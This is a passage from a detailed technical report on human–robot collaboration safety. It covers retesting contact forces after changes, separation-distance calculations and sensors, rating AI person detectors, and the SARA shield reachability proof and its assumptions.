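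Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, studied how much results vary when different laboratories perform the same test under slightly different conditions. They noted that integrators who wanted to assess their own robot cells still found the exact procedure unclear. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (2021) proposed three rounds of comparisons between laboratories to bring them to a common standard.

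A sensible integrator would therefore leave a margin. Aiming for 250 newtons instead of 280 would keep the actual force below 280 even if the instrument read 10 percent too low. To meet that target, the UR10e would have to slow from 0.28 to about 0.22 metres per second at the worse of its two test points.

### Who signs off

In Europe, responsibility is divided between the arm's manufacturer and the integrator, in line with the two parts of the standard. Universal Robots supplies the arm with a declaration of incorporation, the document for a partly completed machine. The integrator then signs the declaration of conformity for the finished cell and attaches the CE mark. DGUV specifies that the plate on the cell must carry the integrator's name and address, since the plate on the arm isn't enough. The customer also receives operating instructions and the force and pressure limits for each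 expected contact.

An outside testing body can examine the arm's safety functions or repeat the force measurements, and a customer may insist on it. But European law lets the integrator declare conformity for an ordinary cell like this one without outside approval. Following the 2025 standard now supports that declaration, because *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the standard to the European Commission's list of recognised standards.

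Many factories buy an arm and build the cell themselves. Nelson Shea warns that they may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. Part 2 covers whoever does the integration, so these factories have to carry out the assessment and write the manual themselves.

After the handover, the employer has its own duties. In Germany these include a separate risk assessment of the workplace and regular inspections, which DGUV says should be done every year. Inspectors look for visible damage and test the safety functions. They also have to consider whether worn joints or brakes have changed the contact forces.

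### A new gripper, part or program

The approval covers the cell as the integrator measured it. DGUV lists changes to parts and programs, rebuilding, wear, crashes and repairs as events that can alter the contact forces. After wear or a repair, the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements may be enough. Ferraro and colleagues point out that Part 1 requires the manufacturer's instructions to state which tests are necessary after a component of the arm is replaced.

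A cell that passed can fail after a small change. Suppose the UR10e passed at 250 newtons and the factory switches to blanks that weigh 3 kg more. ISO's estimate of the arm's effective mass rises from about 11 to 14 kg, and the peak force on a clamped hand rises by 13 percent, to about 282 newtons, so the cell would fail at the same speed. A new gripper can also add weight, and its corners may be narrower. A new program can be just as important, because moving the handover point 20 cm closer to the base could raise the force as much as it did in the UR10e test.

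Retesting an arm after a change can take hours. Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to prepare each test position and around six attempts to find the fastest permissible speed, with three repeats of each test. This took 0.87 hours per position and body part, or 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts, not counting pressure measurements or changes to the path. They conclude that a minor adjustment can take up to a working day, which makes such arms uneconomical for jobs that change frequently. A factory that changed parts every week would spend about 260 hours a year on force tests.

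One proposal is to map in advance how hard a given arm hits each body part at different speeds and positions. With such a map, the integrator could start close to the right speed and need fewer attempts, but would still have to make the final measurement.

An integrator could also plan for changes from the start by testing the heaviest blank and the sharpest one at the highest speed the safety functions allow, in the positions where the arm hits hardest. A lighter, blunter part that follows the same path should then stay below the measured values. A part with a sharper edge than any tested would need its own pressure test, even if it weighed less.

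## A work area where the robot stops before anyone reaches it

A factory can avoid most of those force tests if its arm never touches anyone while moving. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm while the nearest person is still out of its reach. A sharper workpiece then matters less, because it should be still by the time a hand reaches it, but a heavier one still matters because the arm takes longer to stop. The designer has to work out how far away the person must be when the arm starts to react.

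### The separation distance

ISO calls this gap the protective separation distance. Its formula comes from ISO/TS 15066. If the person and the arm keep a constant speed until the arm brakes, the formula is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains each term and gives an example for an arm moving at 1 metre per second.

| Term | What it covers | Example | Distance |
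|---|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | The person's approach while the system reacts and the arm brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| v_r × T_r | The arm's travel before it begins to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| B | The arm's braking distance | | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it | | 0.10 m |
| Z_d | The error in locating the person | | 0.05 m |
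| Z_r | The error in locating the robot | | 0.005 m |
| S | | | about 1.05 m |

The robot's positioning error makes up half a percent of the total distance, so calibrating the arm to a hundredth of a millimetre would barely reduce it. Another tenth of a second of reaction time would add 26 cm, because the person would walk 16 cm further and the arm would travel 10 cm further before it starts to brake.

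ISO prescribes assuming a speed of 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, when no sensor measures how fast the person is moving. For gaps under half a metre it prescribes 2 metres per second, because a hand can move faster than a body. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people did an assembly job beside a virtual robot. Their movements supported both figures, but none of them had a reason to run. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds of the example and reach the arm before it stopped.

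The required distance grows quickly with the arm's speed. With the same braking strength, the arm in the example needs 0.64 m at 0.5 m/s and 2.08 m at 2 m/s. Even at very low speed it needs about a third of a metre, mainly to cover the reaction time and the hand's intrusion. That distance is too large for a handover.

Factories usually simplify the calculation by dividing the floor into areas. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the common arrangement, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one. The arm can restart by itself once the person has left, but this is safe only if the sensor covers every place within the arm's reach where someone could stand. A light curtain detects a person crossing it but not someone already inside,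 so it normally needs a reset button outside the cell.

Published examples can understate the distance needed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of only 0.236 m for a UR10e moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the sensor's terms. It assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 50 mm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 250 mm, which would raise the result to about 0.44 m. A stopping distance of 50 mm would fit an arm braking from 1 metre per second in the same time.

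### What the sensors detect, and how fast

Marvel and Norcross explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that the sensors are usually outside the robot. The integrator therefore has to add up the delays of separate devices.

The intrusion allowance C depends on the smallest object a sensor can detect. For objects up to 40 mm thick, ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective devices, uses C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the object's size in millimetres. A light curtain that can detect a 14 mm finger needs no allowance, and one that detects nothing smaller than a 30 mm hand needs 128 mm. Above 55 mm, the sensor could miss an outstretched arm, and the allowance rises to 850 mm.

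The table compares four kinds of device. The delays and performance levels are typical of commercial products, and individual models differ.

| Device | Smallest object it detects | Delay | Performance level | Allowance for reaching in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 14–40 mm (finger or hand) | 0.01–0.03 s | up to e | 0–208 mm |
| Laser scanner | 30–70 mm (hand or leg) | 0.06–0.1 s or more | d | 128–850 mm |
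| Radar | A moving body | about 0.1 s | d | 850 mm |
| Safety-rated 3D camera | 55–200 mm (forearm or body) | 0.1–0.3 s | c or d | 388–850 mm |

Light curtains are the fastest and most reliable sensors because each beam is either blocked or unblocked, and the device can test this many times per second. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a dedicated standard, IEC 61496, covers curtains of Type 4, the highest grade. But a curtain monitors only a flat plane, while a scanner or camera covers an area or a volume. Radar still works in dust and smoke that would block light.

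DGUV calculates safety distances for a camera or 3D scanner mounted above a robot, assuming 0.3 seconds for reaction and stopping and a location error of 50 mm. A device that detects 200 mm objects needs a distance of 1,580 mm, one that detects 70 mm objects needs 1,450 mm, and one that detects 55 mm objects needs 973 mm. Going from 200 to 70 mm shortens the distance by only 130 mm, while going from 70 to 55 mm shortens it by 477 mm. These distances start at the edge of the robot's whole reach, so they don't include the arm's own travel.

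A 3D zone also can't extend down to the floor, because the sensor would detect the floor as an intrusion. DGUV's institute asked 43 school pupils aged 14 or over to crawl under an invisible zone. With a gap of 300 mm, 41 succeeded. Most of those 41 also got under at 250 mm, but only one did at 200 mm. ISO 13855 now limits the gap to 200 mm if the device is used only to detect people walking in, unless a risk assessment justifies 300 mm.

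### Why an AI person detector is hard to rate

A laser scanner stops the robot arm for a delivery cart just as it does for a person. A camera with a neural network could tell them apart. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector, which is meant to stop a robot arm when a person comes near but let it continue when an automated vehicle passes.

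The network needs a performance level if it can overrule the scanner and keep the arm moving, because the arm could then hit a person the network mistakes for a cart. It does not need one if it can only slow the arm earlier than the scanner would, because the scanner still stops the arm when the network misses a person. However, only a network that can overrule the scanner removes unnecessary stops.

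A neural network can miss a crouching worker even when its hardware works correctly. Such a miss is a design mistake, and the failure rate used to determine a performance level doesn't include design mistakes. Engineers normally prevent them by checking the software against a precise specification, but nobody can specify exactly what a person looks like in every image. Kurzidem and colleagues instead treat the training data as the specification. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network from the safety goal. They repeat testing and correction until the evidence is convincing.

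Verifying the detector by testing alone would take a very large amount of data, as it would for a learned policy. If someone comes near the arm once a minute, the detector can miss at most one approach in 60 million to meet level d, and showing this would take about 180 million recorded approaches with no misses. Checking several images per second helps less than it seems to, because whatever hides a person in one image, such as a stack of crates, usually hides them in the next. A second network trained on similar data may miss the same person.

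Detectors also have to locate people quickly and accurately. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used four detectors to slow a KUKA arm when a worker came close. The delays below are the longest recorded in five minutes, measured from the sensor's first chance to react until the arm had slowed.

| What the detector finds | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Largest position error |
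|---|---|---|---|
| The body's joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| A box around the person | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.77 m |
| The person's outline | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.42 m |
| The outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The most accurate detector was the slowest, and its delay alone adds more distance than the total in the worked example. The detector that draws boxes failed to detect people in some poses. The large errors in the second and third rows may come partly from having too few reference markers to match the point on the body that the detector picked.

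The delays will shrink, since the networks date from the 2010s and ran on a graphics card from 2018. The error figures are a bigger problem for a safety case. Bricher and Müller calculated them from average errors and standard deviations, and individual errors can be considerably larger than these figures. They describe the system as a feasibility study, not a certified product. It shortened a screwing task by about 15 percent compared with a laser scanner.

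Several documents cover parts of the problem. IEC TS 62998-1, *Safety of machinery*, applies to sensors that detect people or distinguish them from other objects, and Kurzidem and colleagues use it to assign a performance level to their network. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to guard an AI system. ISO also has a report on applying ordinary machine risk assessment to machine learning.

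None of these gives a full procedure for developing such a detector. ISO/IEC TS 22440 should come closer, but it was still unfinished in April 2026. In a conference abstract, the functional safety consultancy exida says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore borrowed their procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. Certification bodies are also going ahead without a finished standard. The Danish Technological Institute, for example, offers to examine machines that use AI for safety functions.

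### Measuring the stopping distance on site

The braking distance in the formula depends on the payload, the pose and the condition of the brakes, so a manufacturer's figure may not be accurate for a particular cell. An industry blog post, *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), argues that better stopping data from manufacturers would improve separation monitoring.

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021) checks the sensor, the controller and the brakes together. The tester measures the distance between the arm and an object representing the person once the arm has come to a full stop. If the risk assessment doesn't specify how much distance must remain, it is:

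S_D = C + Z_D + S_H

S_H is the distance a person could have walked before the arm stopped. In the example, 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.64 = 0.79 m should remain between the arm and an object that stands still. If only 0.70 m remains, the arm travelled 9 cm further than the designer assumed, and the integrator has to enlarge the zone or slow the arm.

High-speed camera footage shows when the object entered the zone, when the arm began to slow and when it stopped, so testers can tell a slow sensor from weak brakes, which they can't do from the remaining distance alone. At 200 images per second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 mm between images. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* uses such a camera for laser sensors that monitor a volume. The test should use the heaviest payload and the highest speed the safety functions allow, with the arm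 stretched out, since a test with an empty gripper could miss the longest stopping distance.

### Testing controllers that dodge

Some controllers steer the arm around a person instead of stopping it. A common design adds a virtual push away from the nearest obstacle:

V = V_max / (1 + e^(α × (2d/ρ − 1)))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, ρ is the distance at which the push has almost faded, and α sets how abruptly the push grows. The push is at half its maximum strength when d is half of ρ.

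Escobedo, Nechyporenko and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Systematic Evaluation of Obstacle Avoidance and Object-Aware Controllers*, propose a common set of tests, which they first presented at a conference in 2022. They put three controllers, one of them their own, through the same simple encounters with obstacles and examined three aspects of the movement:

- Can the arm move in the direction of the push? A nearly straight arm can hardly pull back along its own length.
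- Is the movement smooth? They track speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes.
- Which points on the arm does the controller protect? Fixed points leave gaps between them. A controller that always protects the point nearest the obstacle may suddenly switch from the elbow to the wrist, which makes the arm jolt.

Researchers have found that avoidance controllers often ignore the arm's geometry, jump between protected points and move unsteadily. Ignoring the geometry matters most for safety, because a straight arm has its highest effective mass in the direction in which it can hardly retreat, so avoidance is least effective where a collision would be hardest.

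An arm can move smoothly and still get too close to a person. *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) scores both safety and lost productivity. It places virtual regions around the robot and the obstacle and measures how much of their volume overlaps when the separation fails.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the robot predict the smallest safety margin each action could leave. In tests, the real margin should fall below the prediction in no more than a chosen share of trials. The tests would also add sensor noise, hide the person from view and record how long the robot takes to return to a safe state. The chosen share is critical, because at 1 percent, a robot that meets someone every minute would fall below its predicted margin about once every 100 minutes.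 Many of those cases would not end in contact, but one in 100 is still far from one failure in 60 million approaches.

### Does the arm stop too often?

Pagliarani and colleagues also object to relying only on avoiding contact, because the robot may stop or back away so often that meaningful collaboration becomes impossible. They give no figures but cite a 2017 survey by Lasota, Fong and Shah.

The worked example supports them, at least for a workbench. While a worker stands 0.8 m from the arm, the arm can move no faster than about 0.7 m/s. With a sensor that detects only whole bodies, the intrusion allowance rises to 0.85 m and the required distance is more than a metre even for an arm that barely moves, so the arm would have to stand still while the worker was at the bench.

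Frequent stops can also make a cell less safe. DGUV expects that people who keep entering a zone by accident will be tempted to tamper with the sensor. In its virtual-reality study, some people avoided the zone's edge, while others accepted violations that delayed them only slightly.

People who favour separation can reply that crude sensing causes most unnecessary stops. According to Thumm and colleagues, methods that continuously track a person's pose let the arm keep working with someone only about 0.2 m away. Working at that distance requires a much shorter delay than in the example and almost no intrusion allowance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* addresses lost efficiency by distinguishing people from machines, which again raises the problem of rating the detector.

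A fence may also be used instead of stopping the robot when someone approaches. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* considers the same job, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage, with a fence, with fixed sensors and with a safety zone that moves with the robot. A robot that pauses when someone walks up and then restarts by itself loses little time compared with a fenced one.

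When a robot handles sharp workpieces, it can sometimes move faster if it stops before contact than if contact is allowed. In the tests on pig tissue, edges easily cut clamped skin at 0.25 metres per second, so an arm that might press a steel edge into a trapped hand has to move more slowly than that. The same arm could move at 0.7 metres per second under separation monitoring. Bricher and Müller add that most heavy industrial arms lack the sensors needed to limit contact forces.

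Pagliarani and colleagues call separation essential in industry, but they also want robots to have light, yielding bodies, because avoidance fails when the sensors lose track of someone or the controller wrongly predicts where that person is going. At the assembly bench, the arm could swing the bracket across under separation monitoring, then slow to a speed that is safe for contact before it reaches the worker's hand. Bricher and Müller's system slows its arm in this way instead of stopping it. With this combined approach, the integrator has to both install the sensors and do the force tests.

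## A controller that proves each movement safe

The arm is easy to slow before it reaches the worker's hand when a program fixes the arm's path in advance. A learned policy has no fixed path, so the controller has to calculate whether the next movement could injure someone while the arm is already moving.

Thumm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built SARA shield (short for "Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis"), a program that proves each movement of a robot arm safe. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it keeps the arm's energy in any collision below set limits. They first posted the work in December 2024, and *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted it in 2025.

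SARA shield is a safety shield, a separate program that checks each movement a controller proposes and replaces any movement it cannot prove safe. It uses only the proposed movement, so the proof holds for any controller. An earlier version stopped the arm before anyone could touch it, but SARA shield allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is low enough.

### One control cycle

The policy proposes a goal, such as a new position for the gripper, and the shield plans a movement towards it. It then repeats the following steps in every control cycle, which lasts 6 milliseconds on the test robot, a Schunk arm:

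1. The shield takes the next piece of the planned movement, one cycle long.
2. It appends a complete braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a standstill along the same path, as a train brakes on its track.
3. It computes everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be until the arm has stopped.
4. If the two regions overlap, contact is possible, and the shield works out whether that contact could clamp the person.
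5. It compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, type of contact and shape of tool.
6. If every check passes, the arm makes the short movement. If any check fails, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

For every short interval, every link of the arm and every body part, the check amounts to:

no contact possible, or (clamping ruled out and E < E_free), or (clamping possible and E < E_clamp)

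E is the arm's kinetic energy, and the other two values are the limits for free and clamped contact. A failed check often delays the arm only briefly, because the shield tries again in the next cycle. The arm may slow for a few hundredths of a second and then pick up speed. The whole calculation took about 0.4 milliseconds on average.

### Everywhere a person could be

The regions in step 3 come from reachability analysis. A reachable set contains every position and speed that a robot or person could have within a given time, starting from any state that fits the measurements. Computing this set exactly is usually impossible, so the shield uses a larger set that is certain to contain it. The shield therefore detects every possible collision, but it may also brake the arm when no collision was possible.

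*SaRA*, the TUM software library that predicts these regions for people, represents each body part as a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. The capsules grow with time because the shield allows for every body part moving at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction. For example, a tracking system might locate a hand to within 1 cm and report its position 20 milliseconds late. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the capsule has to grow by 1 cm for the tracking error and 35 cm for the hand's possible movement, or 36 cm in total. If the arm is moving slowly enough to stop in 0.1 seconds, the total is 20 cm.

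A fixed stop zone must always allow for the longest stopping distance. The shield uses the arm's current speed and direction, so an arm moving away from the worker can often continue at full speed.

### Why the arm stays safe from one cycle to the next

The proof shows by induction that the controller always has a braking manoeuvre in reserve that has passed the check. The controller has one at the start, and if it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next.

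- At the start, the arm is standing still. The reserve manoeuvre is simply to stay still, which the shield counts as safe.
- Now suppose the controller has a checked manoeuvre in reserve in some cycle. The shield checks a new piece of movement together with the braking that would follow it. If the check passes, the arm makes the movement, and the new braking manoeuvre becomes the reserve.
- If the check fails, the arm begins the old reserve manoeuvre. The rest of that manoeuvre has already passed the check, so it is the reserve for the next cycle.

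The controller therefore always has a safe option. The old manoeuvre remains safe even though the person has moved since the check, because the reachable set already included everywhere the person could get to before the arm stopped. Computing that set requires an upper limit on how fast people move.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, so developers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the policy. If a policy kept aiming the gripper at the worker's face, the arm would be useless, but it would still slow down or stop in time to avoid injuring the worker.

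### Ruling out a trapped hand

The energy limits for sharp tools are much lower if the contact could clamp someone. The shield therefore has a map of the fixed objects around the arm, such as the table, walls and floor. It treats a contact as free only if it can show that the arm could not trap the body part against one of those objects or between two of its own links.

The simplest case is a hand that can't reach the table in time. In close work, though, the hand is nearly always within reach of the table, so the shield also accepts other grounds for ruling out clamping:

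- The gap is wider than the body part. Thumm and colleagues use the 95th percentile of body measurements, so about one person in 20 is larger. They assume that someone tells the system when a particularly large person works beside the robot.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the surface.
- The arm's construction prevents the two links from closing on each other.

The shield calculates a lower bound on how fast all points of a link are moving away from the table. Checking only the point nearest the table would miss a link that turns so that its near end rises while its far end comes down on a hand. To find the bound, the shield takes the speed in the middle of each interval and subtracts the most that the speed could change before the interval ends, given the arm's acceleration and the limits on its joints.

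A person can also get two body parts caught at once. Two stacked hands, each 3 cm thick, could get stuck in a 5 cm gap that is too wide to trap either hand alone. The shield treats body parts that might touch as a single part, adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their clamping limits.

### How much energy the arm may have

DLR's safe motion unit, the earlier method that looks up a safe speed in injury data, needs to know the direction of a contact before it happens. SARA shield avoids this by using the kinetic energy of the moving arm, which has no direction:

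E = ½ q̇ᵀ B q̇

Here q̇ lists the joint speeds, and B describes the arm's inertia in its current pose. For a contact partway along the arm, the shield leaves out the joints beyond that point. The total also includes movement that would not contribute to the collision, such as sideways movement past the hand, so the arm sometimes moves more slowly than it needs to.

The table shows the limits for a hand. The speeds are calculated for an effective mass of 4 kg, assuming all of the energy is in the direction of contact.

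| What hits the hand | Limit, clamped | Limit, free | Speed, clamped | Speed, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt housing | 0.49 J | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| 90-degree wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J | 0.16 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| Pointed corner (called an "edge") | 0.02 J | 0.375 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.67 m/s |

The limit for a blunt blow to the face is 0.11 J, and for the chest it is 1.6 J.

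A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt housing because the two limits are based on different harms. The blunt limits come from ISO and relate to pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from the experiments on pig tissue, which tested for skin damage. A blow from the wedge could therefore leave the skin intact and still hurt more than the ISO limit allows for a blunt arm. The blunt limit is also very cautious for a hand in mid-air, since it is the same for free and clamped contact.

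*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adapts the shield to policies that output a series of moves at once. If SARA shield received those moves one at a time, the arm would stop at each of them or skip some, so the new version plans one smooth movement through all of them and checks it about 1,000 times per second. Its energy limits differ from those in the earlier work. When the robot takes a block from someone's hand, its kinetic energy is limited to 0.014 J if the hand could get clamped and 0.265 J if it is free. When the robot feeds someone with a fork, the limit is 0.001 J, because the fork might hit an eye. For an effective mass of 4 kg, that is about 2 cm per second.

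The induction works with any set of limits, so it cannot show that a particular limit is low enough. Engineers can also use the limits without the proof. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe an unfenced robot that soldered cables in a motor factory and slowed down when a neural network detected someone nearby. They report a peak energy of 0.295 J, below SARA shield's limit of 0.49 J for a hand. Their figure covers only the movements they measured, whereas the shield's proof covers every movement the policy could propose.

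### How much work the arm gets done

A controller could keep people safe by never moving the arm, so Thumm and colleagues also measured how much the shield slows the work. Six people each did five tasks next to a stationary robot: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling robot parts. A motion-capture system made a three-minute recording of each person doing each task, 30 recordings in all.

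The team then simulated an arm moving back and forth between two places on the same table and calculated how far it would get under each safety method. The results table gives this progress as a percentage of the progress made with no safety method. The last column converts the average into the time needed for a movement that would otherwise take 10 seconds.

| Method | Progress | Time for a 10-second movement |
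|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 147 s |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 26 s |
| Stop at the last possible moment (dynamic separation monitoring) | 59.2% | 17 s |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 16 s |
| Safe motion unit, with the shield's limits for clamped contact | 83.4% | 12 s |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | 12 s |
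| SARA shield | 92.6% | 11 s |

These figures are for a blunt tool. With sharp tools, SARA shield reached 92.5 percent, because most of the possible contacts were free.

The fixed stop zone did badly mainly because of the tasks. People who work in the robot's reach are nearly always within 1.17 m of its base, so the arm hardly moved. In a cell where someone walks past twice an hour, the same zone would interrupt the work very little. The comparison with dynamic separation monitoring is more informative because both methods use the same predictions of where people could be. Dynamic separation monitoring scores 33 points lower because it requires the arm to be at a complete stop wherever contact is possible. Distinguishing free from clamped contact accounts for about 10 of those points.

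The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated arm. To check whether this mattered, the team had a user do the tasks next to the real arm, with the shield set for a pointed corner. The arm achieved 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for dynamic separation monitoring. People probably would not have to change their behaviour much for the shield to work well.

The sensors matter more, because the team used a laboratory motion-capture system and the results would be worse with a typical factory camera. The body-joint detector that Bricher and Müller tested had position errors of up to 0.21 m and delays of up to 0.31 seconds, although the delay included the time the arm took to slow down. With those figures, each capsule would have to grow by about 0.7 m, compared with 0.04 m in the earlier example. An arm at a workbench would then be at its contact speed almost all the time.

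### Measuring the collisions

To test clamped contacts, Thumm and colleagues drove the arm into a certified force gauge from Pilz, a safety equipment manufacturer. They used four tool shapes, set the gauge to imitate five body parts, and took five measurements for each combination. None of the 100 readings exceeded its limit.

The blunt-tool tests used ISO's force limits. No standard gives force limits for sharp tools, so the sharp-tool tests used limits calculated from the energy limits with the formula F = √(2kE), where k is the stiffness of the body part and E is the energy limit. For a pointed corner against a hand, this gives 55 newtons. The sharp-tool tests therefore show that the arm stayed within the energy limit, but not that a corner pressing with 55 newtons leaves skin intact.

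The team also entered the position of the body part manually, so that the shield would treat the gauge as a trapped hand or face. The tests therefore covered how the arm slowed and the resulting force, but not the tracking of a real person.

The result is still useful because a similar calculation let the Franka arm that Kirschner and colleagues tested exceed the force limit for a clamped hand. SARA shield also assumes that the arm's energy before contact determines the peak force. This assumption held for the Schunk arm, but an integrator would have to repeat the measurements for any other arm model.

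For free contacts, the arm hit a pendulum weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with the shield's limit set to one of five values from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The team used the height of each swing to calculate how much energy the pendulum had received, which was below the limit in all 145 collisions.

This is weaker evidence than the force tests. A moving mass that hits a stationary one of equal mass passes on all of its energy if they bounce apart perfectly, but only a quarter if they don't bounce apart at all. An arm with up to four times the permitted energy could therefore produce a swing within the limit. Thumm and colleagues assumed a perfect bounce because both surfaces were stiff, but they acknowledge that the low readings at higher speeds might mean the assumption was wrong. The lightest pendulum also weighed almost twice the 0.6 kg that ISO assigns to a hand.

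### What the proof is worth when an assumption fails

The proof shows that the arm's energy is below the limit whenever someone touches it, provided that the assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the remaining protection depends on which one.

Some failures weaken the protection gradually. The shield assumes that no body part approaches at more than 1.6 metres per second, but ISO's figure is 2 metres per second for gaps under half a metre, the short distances the shield is designed for. If a hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving towards it at 1 metre per second and braking evenly in 0.3 seconds has to start braking when the hand is 63 cm away to be still when it arrives, ignoring delays. The table shows what happens if the hand is faster.

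| Speed of the hand | Speed of the arm at contact | Energy with an effective mass of 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 0.07 J |
| 3 m/s | 0.44 m/s | 0.38 J |

Even in the last case, the arm would be within the 0.49 J limit for a blunt contact but far above the 0.02 J limit for a pointed corner and a clamped hand. Using 2 metres per second in the calculation would be a simple improvement, though the arm would brake somewhat earlier.

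The table gives only the arm's energy. Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so they leave out the speed of the hand. Like the safe motion unit they criticise, their method treats the person as standing still when it calculates how hard the collision would be, although it allows for movement when it predicts where someone could be. A 0.6 kg hand moving at 1.6 metres per second has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, which is above the limit for a blunt contact even if the arm is stationary. No controller can stop people from knocking their hands against a stationary arm, and most methods that permit contact make the same assumption. But it isn't unusual for a worker to reach quickly for a bracket while the arm is bringing it closer, and the proof covers only the arm's share of the energy in that collision.

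Other failures can remove the protection entirely. If a stack of crates hides the worker's hand and the tracking system places it half a metre away, the shield computes a reachable set around the wrong point. Every check may pass, and the arm could still hit the hand at full speed. The induction is still valid, but it applies to the wrong hand position. An assumed maximum error of 5 cm is true only if the tracking system stays within it every time, including when someone crouches, wears a loose coat or stands behind another person. Showing this raises the same difficulty as rating an AI person detector.

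The map of fixed objects is easier to get right, but it is also easier to forget to update. If someone parks a trolley beside the arm and nobody adds it to the map, the shield may treat a hand between the arm and the trolley as free to move. For a pointed corner, this raises the energy limit from 0.02 to 0.375 J, an almost nineteenfold increase. The model of the arm can also be wrong. If the arm has an effective mass of 4 kg and picks up a part 3 kg heavier than the controller assumes, it has 75 percent more kinetic energy than the shield calculates.

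The proof also leaves out sustained pressing. It covers the force peak at the start of a collision, and it counts a stationary arm as safe even if it is holding someone's hand against the table. In the force tests, a separate sensor on the tool detected contact and made the arm react within 0.1 seconds. Without a safeguard like this, a person could be trapped until somebody released the arm.

The injury limits are perhaps the least certain part. Kirschner and colleagues later found that a wedge sliding along pig skin opened it at 2.68 J, and that sliding blows needed more than twice as much energy as perpendicular ones. If that ratio holds for the wedge, a perpendicular blow would open the skin below about 1.3 J, but the shield allows 2.0 J for a free hand.

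Thumm and colleagues call their approach certifiable. A certifier would have to examine the sensors, computer, software and brakes as well as the proof, because a bug in the code or a worn brake can make the robot unsafe even if the algorithm is correct. An advantage of the approach is that engineers can measure the tracking error, the stopping time and the arm's inertia separately, and none of those tests depends on which policy is running.

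### Certifying a path around fixed objects

The shield slows the arm along its path but doesn't change the path, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (Long, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling fixed obstacles that certifies the path of the whole arm, including the elbow, before the arm moves.

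The method divides all possible combinations of joint angles into a grid of cells. For every 1 cm cube of space around the robot, the software calculates in advance which arm poses would occupy it. This takes 50 minutes and is necessary only once per robot. For each new task, the process is much faster:

1. A depth camera records which cubes contain objects.
2. The software marks a cell as unsafe if any pose in it might touch an object. It marks a cell as a goal only if the whole cell lies within the target. This takes about 10 milliseconds.
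3. A search finds a route to a goal through safe cells only, in roughly 100 milliseconds.
4. The robot's ordinary software moves the arm along that route.

Checking one pose per cell is enough because the grid moves with the arm. Two poses that start in the same cell and receive the same command also share a cell afterwards. Long and colleagues prove this for robots whose movements follow a linear model. For the arm, they use the simplest such model, in which the new joint angles are the old ones plus the commanded change.

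A real arm doesn't follow commands perfectly. Long and colleagues measured an error of 1 cm at the end of the arm, so they enlarged every object by one layer of cubes. If the error were 3 cm, the enlarged branches would completely close a 5 cm gap between them, and the arm couldn't pass through. SARA shield can handle an error of that size by braking only slightly earlier, because it already allows for a person moving tens of centimetres.

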